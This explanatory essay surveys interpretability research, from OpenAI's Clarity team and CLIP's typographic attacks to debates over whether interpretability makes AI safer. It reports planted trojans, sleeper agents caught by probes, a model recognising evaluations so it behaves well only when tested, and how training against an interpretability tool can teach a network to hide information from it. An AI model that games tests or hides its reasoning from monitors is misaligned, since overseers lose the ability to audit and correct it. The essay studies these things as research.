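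This is the kind of test that Olah and colleagues had called for, and the prediction was mostly right, but the explanation was incomplete. When the researchers made the saws invisible, the original agent failed 32.2 per cent of levels because of them, so the edited network must still have had other ways of detecting saws. Attempts to remove more of this ability without harming the rest of its play got only about halfway.

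Feature visualization failed almost completely, producing featureless clouds of colour beyond the first layer. Random shifts, colour penalties, different objectives and more varied game graphics made no noticeable difference, so the researchers had to use dataset examples instead. They believed the network identified objects by small arrangements of pixels, a method that works in the game but behaves unpredictably on the arbitrary images feature visualization searches through.

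### Varied training data

CoinRun varies the arrangement of objects from one game level to the next, but it has few visual patterns and simple rules. Hilton and colleagues found readable features only at the level of objects. They proposed the diversity hypothesis, which holds that readable features tend to form at a given level of abstraction if and only if the training data vary enough at that level. A network can memorise a few game levels that it sees repeatedly, but it needs general features to handle new ones.

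To test this, they chose seven different numbers of training levels and trained two networks for each. Two researchers then judged how many features were interpretable, based on whether each feature consistently picked out the same kind of object and whether its effect on the predicted chance of success made sense. The table shows averages of the scores published in *Understanding RL Vision*.

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable | Range of the four scores |
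|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% | 4–53% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% | 6–23% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% | 10–21% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% | 24–45% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% | 54–90% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% | 75–90% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% | 70–96% |

The trend is strong, but the judges disagreed widely. For one of the networks trained on 100 levels, one judge called 52.5 per cent of the features interpretable and the other 8.75 per cent. The judges did not know how many levels each network had been trained on but could sometimes guess, and they stopped once the trend seemed clear. The researchers called the hypothesis highly unproven. More varied graphics also did not fix feature visualization, so variety is not enough if the task doesn't require the network to use it.

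The 2023 comparison of image classifiers found no gain in interpretability from larger datasets. This suggests that the steep rise in interpretability seen in CoinRun flattens once a network has stopped memorising. The hypothesis could still hold, because ImageNet may already be varied enough and more images don't necessarily bring more variety.

### Neurons for a thing, its picture and its name

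CLIP gave the team a network trained on much more varied material, pictures and captions from the internet. It has one part for images and another for text, and Goh and colleagues studied the image part. Olah co-wrote the study, although he had left OpenAI by the time it came out.

Goh and colleagues found neurons in CLIP that respond to an idea in several forms. One fires for photographs, comics and drawings of Spider-Man, and for an image of the word "spider". InceptionV1 has a neuron for people's faces, but it does not respond significantly to drawn faces or to text. Neuroscientists had reported similar cells in people in 2005, including one that responded to photographs and drawings of the actor Halle Berry and to her written name. Goh and colleagues called the CLIP neurons multimodal after these cells.

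The researchers also counted how many neurons they could interpret, which the work on InceptionV1 had not done. In a sample of 50 neurons from the last convolutional layer, they judged 76 per cent interpretable (95 per cent confidence interval 64 to 88 per cent). Another 18 per cent were polysemantic with interpretable parts, and 6 per cent remained unexplained. These figures are a rough guide because the researchers made the judgments themselves, mostly from visualizations and the examples that activated each neuron most strongly.

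The images that activate a neuron most strongly can mislead, even when the neuron looks simple. The researchers sorted more than 400 images for a neuron that responds to Ghana and other parts of Africa, without knowing how strongly each image had activated it. At high activations they found flags, country names and other national symbols. At medium activations, which are far more common, the neuron seemed to respond mainly to people's ethnicity. Someone checking the network for bias would miss this by looking only at the top examples.

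The study also bears on universality, because the same general kinds of neuron recurred across the four CLIP models that Goh and colleagues examined, though the exact list varied. All four had a neuron for Australia, but not all had one for the United Kingdom. In models without one, a neuron for Europe seemed to cover the United Kingdom. Donald Trump was the only person with a neuron in every model.

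A network can also represent a concept without having a neuron for it. *Multimodal neurons*, OpenAI's summary of the work, reports that CLIP could often recognise staff members' photographs of San Francisco, and sometimes even the neighbourhood. Staff never found a neuron for the city, or a simple combination of neurons such as "California" and "city". They thought the information lay in some other direction in the network's activations, or in a more complicated form.

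Some of the mixed neurons in CLIP responded to things that had nothing in common except a few letters in their names. One responded to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, and another to actors and velociraptors. Perhaps the network did not distinguish the words early in training and never fully separated them. Olah and colleagues had proposed a different origin for the car feature, in which a clean detector came first. Goh and colleagues could not rule out that the shared letters were a coincidence, or that such overlaps in spelling make it easier to pack many features into a layer.

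### Misclassification by written labels

If a neuron responds to both a thing and its name, writing the name on something else might make the network misclassify it. The team called this a typographic attack. They first stuck handwritten labels on household objects, which often changed CLIP's answer. To measure the effect, they printed a word in eight fixed places on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and counted how often the intended class became CLIP's first choice, excluding photographs that CLIP had already put in that class. Without added text, CLIP classified 74.2 per cent of images correctly.

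| Added text | Intended wrong answer | Pixels changed | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| trash | Waste container | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| shark | Great white shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| $$$ | Piggy bank | 6.99% | 36.4% |

The best attacks worked on up to 97 per cent of photographs. They need no access to the network and no special equipment, unlike adversarial patches, which an algorithm has to design.

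Interpretability helped find some of the attacks but not others. The researchers found the attacks that use "trash", "meow" and dollar signs by looking for neurons that responded to particular text. A neuron that fires for piggy banks, for instance, also fires for "price", "cheap" and "$". They found others, such as "shark", "pizza" and "iPod", by trying class names, which doesn't require looking inside the network. Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, was also the first to notice that it was learning to read. Studying the neurons explains why the attacks work and led the researchers to some that a list of class names would not contain, but they could have discovered the weakness without doing so.

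### What carried over to language models

In language models, which have no pixels to optimise, the team's general picture of features has held up better than its practice of treating single neurons as the unit of analysis. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that early comparisons found limited direct matches between neurons in different networks. But it cites a 2024 study that found neurons with consistent, readable meanings in separately trained copies of GPT-2, and evidence that features from sparse autoencoders correspond across models to a significant degree.

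*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) gives a more exact account of what two training runs share, proposing that both arrive at the same arrangement of features but point it in different directions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one network represents plurals by the direction (1, 0) and the past tense by (0, 1), while another uses (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8). Neither direction in the first network matches either one in the second, but rotating the first pair by about 37 degrees produces the second pair.

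If that is right, methods based on activations should transfer between models once someone has found the rotation, but methods based on individual weights should transfer less well. This would be awkward for the Clarity team's approach, which relied on reading weights. The paper's evidence comes from a two-layer network and Pythia-70m, a very small language model. It does not necessarily contradict the matching neurons in GPT-2, because neurons sit inside the layers, while the directions the paper compares lie in the shared stream of numbers that passes between layers, where single axes have no special role.

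Circuits have carried over to language models in a looser form. They often consist of whole components such as attention heads, which move information between words and may each contain thousands of weights. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reviews several circuits that recur. Researchers found that Pythia models of different sizes use consistent circuits to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went out, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Others found attention heads that produce the next item in a sequence, such as Tuesday after Monday, in several families of models. A circuit that matches verbs to their subjects was consistent between English and Spanish, but the study covered only one model.

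*Zoom In* treated universality as a single claim, but newer work suggests that it is several. *What, Where, and How* (2026), which compares models for computer code, separates the concepts that models represent from the layers in which they appear, because models can represent the same concepts in different layers. Ranking languages by how much circuitry they share also gave the same order across models, though the amount of sharing varied.

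A circuit that recurs across examples can look much less uniform when examined in finer detail. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) measures how much the circuits for different examples of the same task reuse the same parts in Google's Gemma-2-2B model. For circuits made of whole components, reuse was between 91 and 100 per cent on every task. At the same setting, reuse for circuits made of sparse autoencoder features was 22 and 29 per cent on the two most consistent tasks, one of which was the task with the names, and between 2 and 5 per cent on three others. Under a stricter setting, no task exceeded 8.4 per cent.

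Circuits made of neurons gave similar results, so replacing mixed neurons with autoencoder features did not make the circuits more consistent. In the task with the names, the features common to many examples represented the fixed wording of the sentence, while the features that picked out the right name varied between examples.

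## The argument that interpretability would make AI safer, and attempts to test it

Olah hoped that understanding how neural networks work internally would help make advanced AI safe, but until late 2019 he had written little about how. That November, Hubinger published an essay explaining Olah's reasons, drawing on their long exchanges. Hubinger warned that the essay was his own interpretation of what Olah believed. In the comments, Olah called it "a pretty accurate description" of his views and gave much of the credit to colleagues and friends.

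The essay lists four ways in which interpretability could help, in Olah's order of importance:

1. Auditing: developers inspect a network before they release it.
2. Deliberate design: developers build better networks because they understand why existing ones work.
3. Feedback on process: developers train a network on how it reaches its answers as well as on the answers.
4. Microscope AI: people read knowledge out of a trained network and do not let it act.

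### Inspecting a network before release

If an audit revealed that a network had learned a dangerous stand-in for the intended goal, developers could discard the network and train another. Hubinger added that they should ideally keep auditing as they build more capable systems, rather than wait until just before release.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a share p = 0.3 of training runs produce a dangerous network, and that an audit catches a share d = 0.8 of those and never rejects a good one. If the developers retrain until a network passes, the chance that they release a dangerous one is

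p(1 − d) / (1 − pd) = 0.06 / 0.76 ≈ 0.08

Without the audit it would be 0.3. The calculation assumes that training runs are independent. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (Charbel-Raphaël, 2023) criticised auditing along with most other safety arguments for interpretability. It quotes Charlie Steiner's objection that one project's attempts are not independent, so developers who don't understand what went wrong will probably get the same fault again. If every version has the fault and the audit's misses are independent, the chance that at least one of five versions slips through is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent. An audit is therefore worth much more if it also reveals the cause. Another objection, from the safety researcher Rohin Shah, is that a less careful company might make the same mistake and release its network anyway.

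Hubinger also added the condition that the AI must not be actively trying to deceive the tools. He later described a case in which even an accurate reading of the network might not be enough. A model that has never had an opportunity to seize power may have no plan for doing so, just as a robot that cleans a factory has no plan for what to do in a jungle. An auditor would find no such plan, but the model might still seize power when it had the opportunity.

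### From the auditing game to planted flaws

The Clarity team wanted audits to find problems reliably. In 2019 it was measuring its progress with an auditing game. One researcher altered a network, for instance so that it labelled any image containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. A second researcher received only the altered network and had to identify the exact change using interpretability tools, without looking at the images the network got wrong. Olah hoped that success at finding faults hidden by a colleague would carry over to faults that nobody had planted.

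Daniel Filan, who reviewed the essay about a year later, asked how often the auditors had won. Nobody answered him in the discussion, and none of the nine articles in the Circuits thread reports a win rate.

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) ran a related test with many more people in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. They planted twelve flaws, called trojans, in the image classifier ResNet-50, each linking a trigger in the image to a wrong answer. They did this by training the network further on ImageNet after altering or relabelling a very small share of the photographs, about one in 3,000 for the patch triggers. The network's accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 2.9 percentage points.

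| Kind of trigger | Example | How often the triggers worked |
|---|---|---|
| A small patch in the image | A smiling emoji gives "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
| A change in the style of the whole image | The texture of elephant skin gives "ice cream" | 82–100% |
| An object that happens to be in the photograph | A fork gives "cicada" | 31–43% |

Half of the patches and styles worked on any image, and the other half only on images of one class. For example, a green star made the network classify a wallet as an orangutan but was meant to have no effect on images of other classes.

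The researchers then used nine methods, including four versions of feature visualization, to make images meant to reveal the triggers. With each method they made 100 images per trojan and kept the ten that scored best on that method's objective. They recruited ten groups of 100 people. Nine groups each saw images from a different method, and the tenth saw images from all nine. For every trojan, participants had to pick the trigger from eight options, so random guesses would be right 12.5 per cent of the time.

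Averaged over the twelve trojans, no single method enabled people to identify the trigger more than 50 per cent of the time. Feature visualization with the Fourier technique of 2017 was among the worst methods. A version that generates the image with a small network did much better, but only when the researchers aimed it at the output for the wrong class. The other leading methods came from research on adversarial attacks. People did best when they saw all nine sets of images, though the margin was not statistically significant. No method reliably revealed the style triggers.

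Images made for neurons inside the network helped less than images made for its output, which casts some doubt on an approach based on studying such neurons. Casper and colleagues thought this was probably because many neurons together recognise a trigger, and each responds mostly to unrelated things. They also tried 16 attribution tools, which mark the parts of an image that influenced the network's answer, on images that already contained a trigger. Most struggled to beat a simple edge detector.

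The task was in some ways easier than the Clarity team's game. Participants chose from a list, whereas the team's auditors had to produce their own diagnosis. The researchers also noted that a network tends to learn a trojan very strongly, so real faults may be harder to find. But the participants were members of the public looking at pictures, without the network's weights or any way to test a guess. The scores are good evidence against relying on pictures alone, but they don't measure how well an expert who could also read circuits would do.

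### Audits of language models

Anthropic has tested a simpler tool on language models, the probe, which is a small classifier trained on a network's activations. Anthropic reported that probes could catch sleeper agents, which are models that researchers have trained to behave well until a trigger appears and then to misbehave. In a later review of his own critique, Charbel-Raphaël wrote that the probes had worked better on new cases than he had expected, but he wanted to know whether they would also work on a model that nobody had trained to be harmful.

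He expected sparse autoencoders to do worse at this task. One trained only on ordinary text, without the trigger, would learn features from activations in which the hidden behaviour never appeared, so he thought no feature for deception would show up. He conceded that the comparison might be unfair and suggested that somebody try it.

In 2025 Anthropic had to audit a model before release without knowing whether anything was wrong with it. On its existing tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed a misalignment rate of zero. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post by Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind, this was because the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action in order to pass. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic therefore changed its activations during the tests. If h is the list of activations and v a direction associated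 with recognising a test, the change has the form

h′ = h − αv

where α sets its strength. With this adjustment the model misbehaved in about 8 per cent of cases.

Interpretability clearly helped here, because the tests had stopped working and adjusting the model's activations partly repaired them. This didn't require anyone to explain how the whole model worked. The 8 per cent figure still came from observing the model's behaviour, and nobody knows the true rate, because the repair was partial and changing the activations could have had other effects. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the same case, Nanda (2025) concluded that this simple method had worked better than more complex ones.

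### Designing networks deliberately

Second, Olah hoped that developers would stop improving networks mainly by trial and error. If they understood why a network worked, they could improve it deliberately and would also know more about how it might fail. He expected this understanding to change attitudes, as it would in bridge building. Someone who has only seen bridges made from piles of wood may not realise what could go wrong with a bigger bridge, but engineers who have seen a proper structural analysis will notice when a design lacks one.

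This would require many more people to do such work. Hubinger reported several of Olah's ideas for attracting them. Interpretability needs less computing power than training the largest models, so researchers outside the big companies could contribute, and Olah thought many discoveries would be easy to make. *Distill* would give researchers academic credit for explaining networks, while the usual conferences mostly rewarded new records on benchmarks. Olah also wanted to recruit neuroscientists and systems biologists, who already knew how to study circuits and pathways.

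Olah accepted the objection that interpretability could speed up the development of dangerous networks by helping people design better ones. He thought the outcome depended on whether designers who understood their networks could beat automated methods such as neural architecture search, in which a program tries out many designs. If they could, AI would advance faster but designers would also understand it better, and he expected the benefit to outweigh the harm. Otherwise, interpretability would not speed up AI development but would still be useful for audits.

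Raemon, a commenter, worried that people might understand enough to build a powerful system but too little to make it safe. Shah, also in the comments, preferred to start from how engineering usually works, which is that people get useful things that do what they want by understanding the parts and putting them together deliberately. He thought the danger Raemon described needed more assumptions.

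Steven Byrnes distinguished understanding what a particular trained network computes from understanding why a design or training method works well. He thought the first would help safety and the second would mostly make AI more capable. Olah replied that many people expect one to lead to the other. An ordinary experiment gives a researcher one or two bits of information about whether the network did better or worse, while looking inside the network could give far more. For example, InceptionV1's neurons for three-dimensional curved surfaces all form in one place, so a designer who wanted the network to handle such surfaces better could add neurons there.

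But Olah admitted that his team had taken a long time to reach that suggestion, while somebody else had got much better results by adding layers at random and trying a dozen other changes. That supports his claim that interpretability was not speeding up AI much in 2019. It also weakens the case for deliberate design, because developers have little reason to adopt a slower method that produces worse networks. When Olah asked respected researchers at leading groups what would make them care about interpretability, almost all said they wanted steps they could take to improve their models.

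Charbel-Raphaël argued in 2023 that work on language models had already helped researchers find better designs, and that the world was not coordinated enough for anyone to publish interpretability research safely. He mostly withdrew this in his later review, judging that interpretability had not significantly increased capabilities, though he did not rule out that it might one day lead to much more efficient training.

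### Training on the process, and the danger of fooling the tool

Developers often train models on human judgements of their output. If a network gives the right answer for a bad reason, the people judging it may not notice, because the fault may never show up in the examples they see. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* suggested in 2018 that people could also judge the decision process. Hubinger reports that Olah compared this to teachers asking students to show their work.

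In the simplest version, training would minimise

L + μP(h)

where L measures errors in the answers, P(h) measures how bad the activations h look to an interpretability tool, and μ sets how much this counts. The 2018 article saw the problem with this straight away. Such training optimises the network to look right to the tool, and the article warned that "this may lead to the model fooling us!"

In an invented example of this, a bank doesn't want its network to use applicants' neighbourhoods when it decides on loans. The network represents the neighbourhood along the direction v = (1, 0), and the tool measures P = (v · h)². If the activations h are (3, 0), the penalty μP is 9μ. Training can remove the penalty by making the network ignore neighbourhoods, which may increase its errors. It can also move the information to the direction (0, 1), where v · h is zero, so that the network gives the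 same answers but the tool no longer detects the information. The penalty is zero in both cases, so it doesn't favour the first solution over the second.

A real layer has a huge number of nearly perpendicular directions, so a network has many places to move the information. It may not even need to move it. When Hilton and colleagues removed the saw feature from their CoinRun agent, the agent could still detect saws in other ways.

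Olah and Hubinger accepted the risk because feedback during training might keep a network from developing in ways nobody can interpret. Charbel-Raphaël was more worried and quoted a maxim from a well-known list of reasons for pessimism about AI: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." The loan example suggests that developers who train against one tool need, at least, to audit with another that played no part in training.

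The Clarity team was also working on model diffing, which means systematically comparing two models and describing what has changed in terms of concepts. This could help an overseer monitor a network as it trains. For example, a diff might show that, since Monday, the network has begun to represent who is watching it. That would be hard to see in a plain comparison of weights, which would give millions of small differences. Hubinger thought that such reports could go to a person with AI assistance, who would step in when something looked wrong.

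Model diffing could also make an audit smaller by letting auditors concentrate on what changed when a company retrained a model for a new purpose. The second researcher in the Clarity team's auditing game could not take this shortcut because they never saw the original network.

Hubinger gave no results for model diffing, and the team's own tools were poorly suited to it, since activation atlases are hard to compare even when two networks differ only slightly. Sparse autoencoders give each network a list of features to compare, but the features changed when Gorton changed the penalty on using them. A difference between two lists could therefore come from the autoencoders rather than the models. A fair test would be to plant a known change in one of two otherwise identical models, then count how often the method finds it and how many nonexistent changes it reports.

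### Using a network as a microscope

Microscope AI would avoid much of the danger by never letting the AI act. Developers would train a network to predict a large body of data and study what it had learned. People could then act on that knowledge themselves. Olah's example was Google Translate. People normally ask it for translations, but a microscope would give them access to all the knowledge of languages that it must contain. Cammarata named the idea, which Carter and Michael Nielsen had shaped.

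Commenters disagreed about what would make this safe. Byrnes thought the important point was that the network would not model the consequences of its own output, and so could not choose an output to manipulate anyone, but he was not sure that a safe way to train such a network exists. Another commenter, Ofer, pointed out that a microscope also has to be trained, and that it differs in how people use it afterwards.

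Olah ranked this route last because he agreed that AI agents would probably be more useful and therefore prevail. He still had some hope that the research community might change course. Hubinger added that a group of developers with a large lead might be able to rely on microscopes for some time, perhaps long enough to work out how to make AI agents safe.

Board games offer a good test, because programs play them better than any person and must have learned something that people don't know. Filan observed that strong Go programs had changed how people play the corners of the board. As far as he knew, though, players had learned this from the programs' moves, and nobody had learned anything new about Go from the networks inside them. Charbel-Raphaël made the same point about chess. Researchers who examined AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that had taught itself the game, looked for concepts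 that people already had and found no fundamentally new ones.

A later study by Schut and colleagues (2023) was more successful. It extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero's internals and helped skilled players learn them, according to a review by Charbel-Raphaël. This is the closest thing so far to a working microscope. Charbel-Raphaël pointed out that AlphaZero is an agent, because it plays games, and that Olah did not have agents in mind. He also expected future AI systems to teach people such concepts directly.

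He also doubted that a pure microscope could discover much. People can already look up facts that are written down, and the AI would have to act to find facts that require experiments. That leaves unnoticed patterns in the data, and he thought that a network able to find very deep ones without experimenting might already be dangerously capable. The argument is weaker for narrow subjects, where a pattern may be hard for people to see but still harmless.

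### Whether anyone can understand a large network

All four routes work better the more of a network people can understand, and Olah thought they could eventually understand all of it. He imagined a reverse compiler, which would turn a network into code that people could read. The code might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, but it would be faithful to the network. Olah told Hubinger that his belief that this was possible was one of the biggest differences between him and many others in AI safety.

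Wei Dai doubted that such a translation made sense, because networks work with continuous quantities and ordinary code works in discrete steps. Goh, who wanted a replacement that lost no accuracy, answered that the readable version would also be numerical code, and that people can understand numerical algorithms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi have since argued, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, that one can define precisely how well an explanation fits a model. Their argument addresses whether faithfulness is a meaningful idea, but it does not show that anyone can find a faithful explanation of a large network, or that people could read it.

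Wei Dai also worried that the approach would be inefficient. He argued that training a network, reading it and then correcting it through feedback is in effect programming by small adjustments, and he saw no reason to expect that to work better than changing a random piece of code bit by bit until it became an AI.

Olah's argument also depended on interpretability remaining possible as models improved, and he drew a conjectured curve of how the clarity of a model's concepts would change as it became more capable. The simplest models, such as linear regressions, are easy to read because each coefficient has an obvious meaning. Slightly more capable models are confusing because they lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need and use muddled ones instead. Beyond that point the concepts become clearer, up to about human level. After that they stay crisp but become increasingly alien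 to people.

Olah's evidence was that stronger networks had seemed clearer to him, as InceptionV1 did compared with AlexNet. When a commenter asked about the Go program AlphaGo Zero, he guessed that it must have concepts human players lack, but hoped that people could learn them with enough effort. Hubinger suspected that the fall in interpretability at the end of the curve might disappear if the person reading the network had help from other AI systems.

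Later evidence does not support the rising part of the curve, at least for image classifiers. In the 2023 study of scale by Zimmermann and colleagues, no newer network was easier to interpret than InceptionV1. Superposition also weakens the reasoning behind the curve, because a larger network has more room for clean concepts but can pack in more features instead. The conjecture has less support now than in 2019, but it isn't refuted, because the study measured how well people could match pictures, and "human level" has no clear meaning for a program that only labels photographs.

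Filan said the strongest argument against this research was that it might be intractable. Even if a network uses concepts close to human ones, he argued, people may not be able to recover them. Human brains contain human concepts by definition, and neuroscientists still can't read most of them from the wiring. He acknowledged that the Circuits articles revealed something about the inside of networks, but the team had inspected neurons and weights by hand, and he did not expect this method to work on much bigger models.

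Olah wrote in the comments that in 2013 hardly anyone expected researchers to understand vision networks as well as they did by 2019, and many thought it impossible. Critics now said that the approach would fail on language models, very large models or models that plan. He called this a reasonable concern, but saw a risk that critics would keep demanding more after each success. The earlier progress is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the approach can work on those models, and vision networks themselves remained mostly unexplained.

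### The dispute over what interpretability is for

By 2023 interpretability had become a popular way into AI safety research. Charbel-Raphaël noted that 14 of the 16 final projects at one training programme that summer were about it, which he thought was far too many. He argued that other methods could probably achieve any goal of interpretability more easily. For instance, researchers can check whether a model deceives people by putting it in situations that give it an incentive to deceive and watching what it does, or by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers.

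Much of his criticism concerned the hope of finding a model's dangerous features by going through all of them. A feature that responds to guns may belong to a system that intends harm or to one that warns the police. The danger depends on how features work together and what the model does in the world, which a list of features doesn't show. He also feared that partial success would create a false sense of control, and that companies would use safety research to make their race for more powerful AI look responsible.

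Richard Ngo replied that nobody can predict the uses of a scientific breakthrough, just as people could not have described the applications of electricity before they knew what it was. Shah, who works at Google DeepMind, expected interpretability to provide new abilities that other safety methods could build on. In a debate between two AI systems, for example, each could criticise the other's internal reasoning as well as its stated arguments. Abram Demski agreed that existing work was unimpressive and concluded that researchers should do better work.

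Ryan Greenblatt agreed with more of the critique. He thought that explaining models from the bottom up, starting with neurons and circuits, would be useful only if it met a very ambitious standard. Researchers would need to explain 90 per cent of what training had put into a randomly chosen part of the model. Roughly, a model rebuilt from their explanation should perform as well as one trained with 90 per cent of the computing power. For a model with a trillion parameters, he estimated that the full explanation would run to 200,000 pages or more.

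By his estimate, existing work fell far short of this. He wrote that the work on curve detectors had recovered about half of the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Because the last improvements in loss take by far the most training, he thought this probably corresponded to well under 10 per cent on his scale, and only for neurons that the team had chosen rather than drawn at random. His standard is harsh, but an audit would need it because even a small unexplained part of a model could contain a rare and dangerous behaviour.

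In his later review, Charbel-Raphaël softened several claims. He had called auditing for deception "out of reach" and now thought that was a little too strong. Sparse autoencoders had worked better than he expected, but their reconstructions of the activations captured only about 65 per cent of the variation, which he thought would make a very poor model. He still could not name a bottom-up technique that beat ordinary methods at a practical task on a realistic model, though he found one company's claim to have done so with sparse autoencoders interesting.

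In late 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team, one of the largest, reached a similar judgement about its own work. It announced that over the past year it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to pragmatic interpretability, which means working directly on problems that matter for safety and measuring progress on concrete tasks. The summary of Robert Wiblin's interview with Nanda, the team's leader, describes the most ambitious vision of interpretability as "probably dead."

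The team's experience with sparse autoencoders was a major reason for this. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recounts that the team spent much of 2024 on them and judged each new version by how accurately it reproduced activations using few features. Scores improved, but nobody knew how much a somewhat better score mattered. The team learned more from practical tests. It had predicted that a classifier built on these features would perform better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. Attempts to make models forget chosen knowledge also had poor results. The team did not claim that full reverse-engineering was impossible or that others should stop trying.

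Leo Gao defended the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He argued that researchers were finding simpler and more faithful circuits, and that understanding the mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is really going on. A commenter under the DeepMind post objected that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the practical benefits of their theories, and would have achieved less if they had pursued only plans that promised results within ten years. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* took a position between Nanda's and Gao's, agreeing with Nanda that researchers need to test their ideas against behaviour and data.

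The argument is now largely about how to judge interpretability research. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues want to judge it by whether it leads to concrete decisions outside the field. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that this test favours whatever beats simpler methods today, even if it explains nothing, because interpretability requires the extra work of examining a model's internals and rival methods don't. The objection is fair for basic science but less persuasive for an audit, where a company has to decide whether to release a model and needs to know which method is most likely to catch a fault.

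## Why interpretability and oversight were separate teams

In 2020 OpenAI had one team that studied the internals of neural networks and another that trained language models on human judgement. Both wanted AI systems that people could trust. OpenAI does not appear to have published a reason for keeping the teams separate. The public evidence consists of slides from one talk, job advertisements, forum posts, interviews and the author lists of papers. Readers can work out who did what from these sources, but any explanation for the separation is an inference.

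The slides are the most useful source. Geoffrey Irving, who worked on oversight at OpenAI, gave the talk on 24 April 2019 in a seminar series that Stanford Effective Altruism, a group at Stanford University, had organised. Irving (2019), in *Safety at OpenAI*, drew a partial chart of the company with branches for capability, safety and policy. Under safety he put four subteams:

- Reflection learned what people want by asking them questions, and looked for answers that they would still endorse after thinking them over.
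- Clarity interpreted the "thoughts" of neural networks.
- Robustness studied what could go wrong even when a network trains for the right objective, such as accidents during training or bad behaviour on unusual inputs.
- Foresight studied how networks change as they grow, partly to help predict when AGI might arrive.

The name Clarity appears on the chart in April 2019, about six months before Hubinger's November essay, previously the earliest known use. The chart also places Clarity and Reflection in the same safety group, which makes their separation look less drastic.

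### The Reflection team in 2020

By 2020 Paul Christiano was leading the Reflection team. He described its work to possible recruits in *Hiring engineers and researchers to help align GPT-3*. According to replies to comments on the post, the team had seven people, with one or two more to come. Customers' programs could send text to GPT-3, OpenAI's main language model, through an online service called the API. The model had learned to predict the next word of internet text, but most customers wanted it to help them with something. Christiano argued that this mismatch mattered to OpenAI's "bottom line".

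The team's earlier work had fine-tuned GPT-3 on human feedback. People compare two outputs, say two summaries A and B of the same article, and a second model, the reward model, learns to give the better one a higher score r. In the usual version, the reward model predicts

P(a person prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If text A scores 1.5 and text B scores 0.4, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 75 per cent. Training first adjusts the scores until the predictions fit people's choices, then adjusts the language model to produce text with high scores, and neither step requires anyone to look at activations.

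The method depends on people being able to tell which output is better. Irving warned that direct feedback might fail once AI systems became stronger than people, because people might no longer judge a system's performance accurately. Christiano's team therefore spent 60 per cent of its effort on extending existing methods to tasks too hard for people to evaluate, mainly summarizing texts longer than its human trainers had time to read. It spent another 20 per cent on applying basic methods to the API. The remaining 20 per cent went to conceptual research on subjects that no one knew how to oversee and to experiments in which people debated each other.

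Debate is a proposal for judging answers that a person could not check alone. Irving and Amanda Askell explained it in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019). Two AI systems argue for different answers, and a person decides which gave the most true and useful information. In their example, one system recommends a holiday in Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that the express service takes only two weeks. The judge can follow this exchange even if they hadn't thought about passports beforehand.

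But a biased judge could reward a misleading debater. Irving and Askell suspected that debate would work for judges above some threshold of ability and fail below it, and they wanted to test this right away with people in place of the AI systems. In one informal trial at OpenAI, two people who knew quantum computing debated how fast a quantum computer could solve a certain logic problem, with one of them lying. Every judge identified the honest debater, though Irving and Askell offered the transcript as an illustration, not as data.

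The team had sceptics within AI safety. Christiano's post quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI safety, who had called the team's recent results relevant to real alignment problems. The team added in a follow-up comment that Yudkowsky still considered its approach "pretty doomed" because he thought it moved the main difficulties into the vaguest part of the plan.

| | Clarity | Reflection |
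|---|---|---|
| Main question | What does a trained network compute? | What do people want, and how can they judge work they can't check alone? |
| Models studied | Mostly InceptionV1; later also a game-playing network and CLIP | GPT-3 |
| Output | Explanations of neurons and circuits, image catalogues, software for making them | Training methods, fine-tuned models, experiments on human judgement |
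| Main publication venue | *Distill* | Machine learning conferences such as NeurIPS |
| Link to products | None that the team described publicly | A fifth of its work concerned the API |

### Questions and skills

Irving's chart best fits the simplest explanation, that OpenAI divided its safety work by research question. People can study what a network computes without asking what anyone wants from it, and Reflection could train GPT-3 on human preferences without examining its internals. But the chart doesn't show why each question needed its own team. Reflection's work ranged from a commercial service to problems nobody knew how to approach, so one team at OpenAI could do quite different kinds of research.

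The skills involved were a bigger obstacle. Christiano wanted recruits who could write code for training large language models and work out why a model was learning badly. They would also maintain software for delegating work to about 70 people. The software took passages from books, collected answers to questions about them, ran a language model on the answers and passed the results to someone else for evaluation. Between one and three people maintained most of his team's code, and only the team used it. Clarity's engineers were building tools that made images of neurons in networks that classify photographs. The two groups could have shared little of this in 2020.

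The two teams were also looking for different people. Irving and Askell used *AI safety needs social scientists*, OpenAI's post about their paper, to advertise full-time jobs for social scientists who would run experiments on human judgement. Olah hoped to convert neuroscientists and systems biologists to interpretability research. These differences are a good reason for two groups to form but a weaker reason for them to stay apart, since Clarity's focus on image classifiers was partly a choice, as the later study of CLIP showed.

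### A programme from Google and a journal

Olah also brought a research programme with him. In a comment on Hubinger's essay, he wrote that he had spent almost seven years studying what goes on inside neural networks. The first three or so included many false starts, such as visualising very small networks. After DeepDream, he needed about two more years to work out how to use it as a scientific tool. Schubert and Carter had also come from Google. Merging this group into a team working on human feedback would have risked losing what made it productive.

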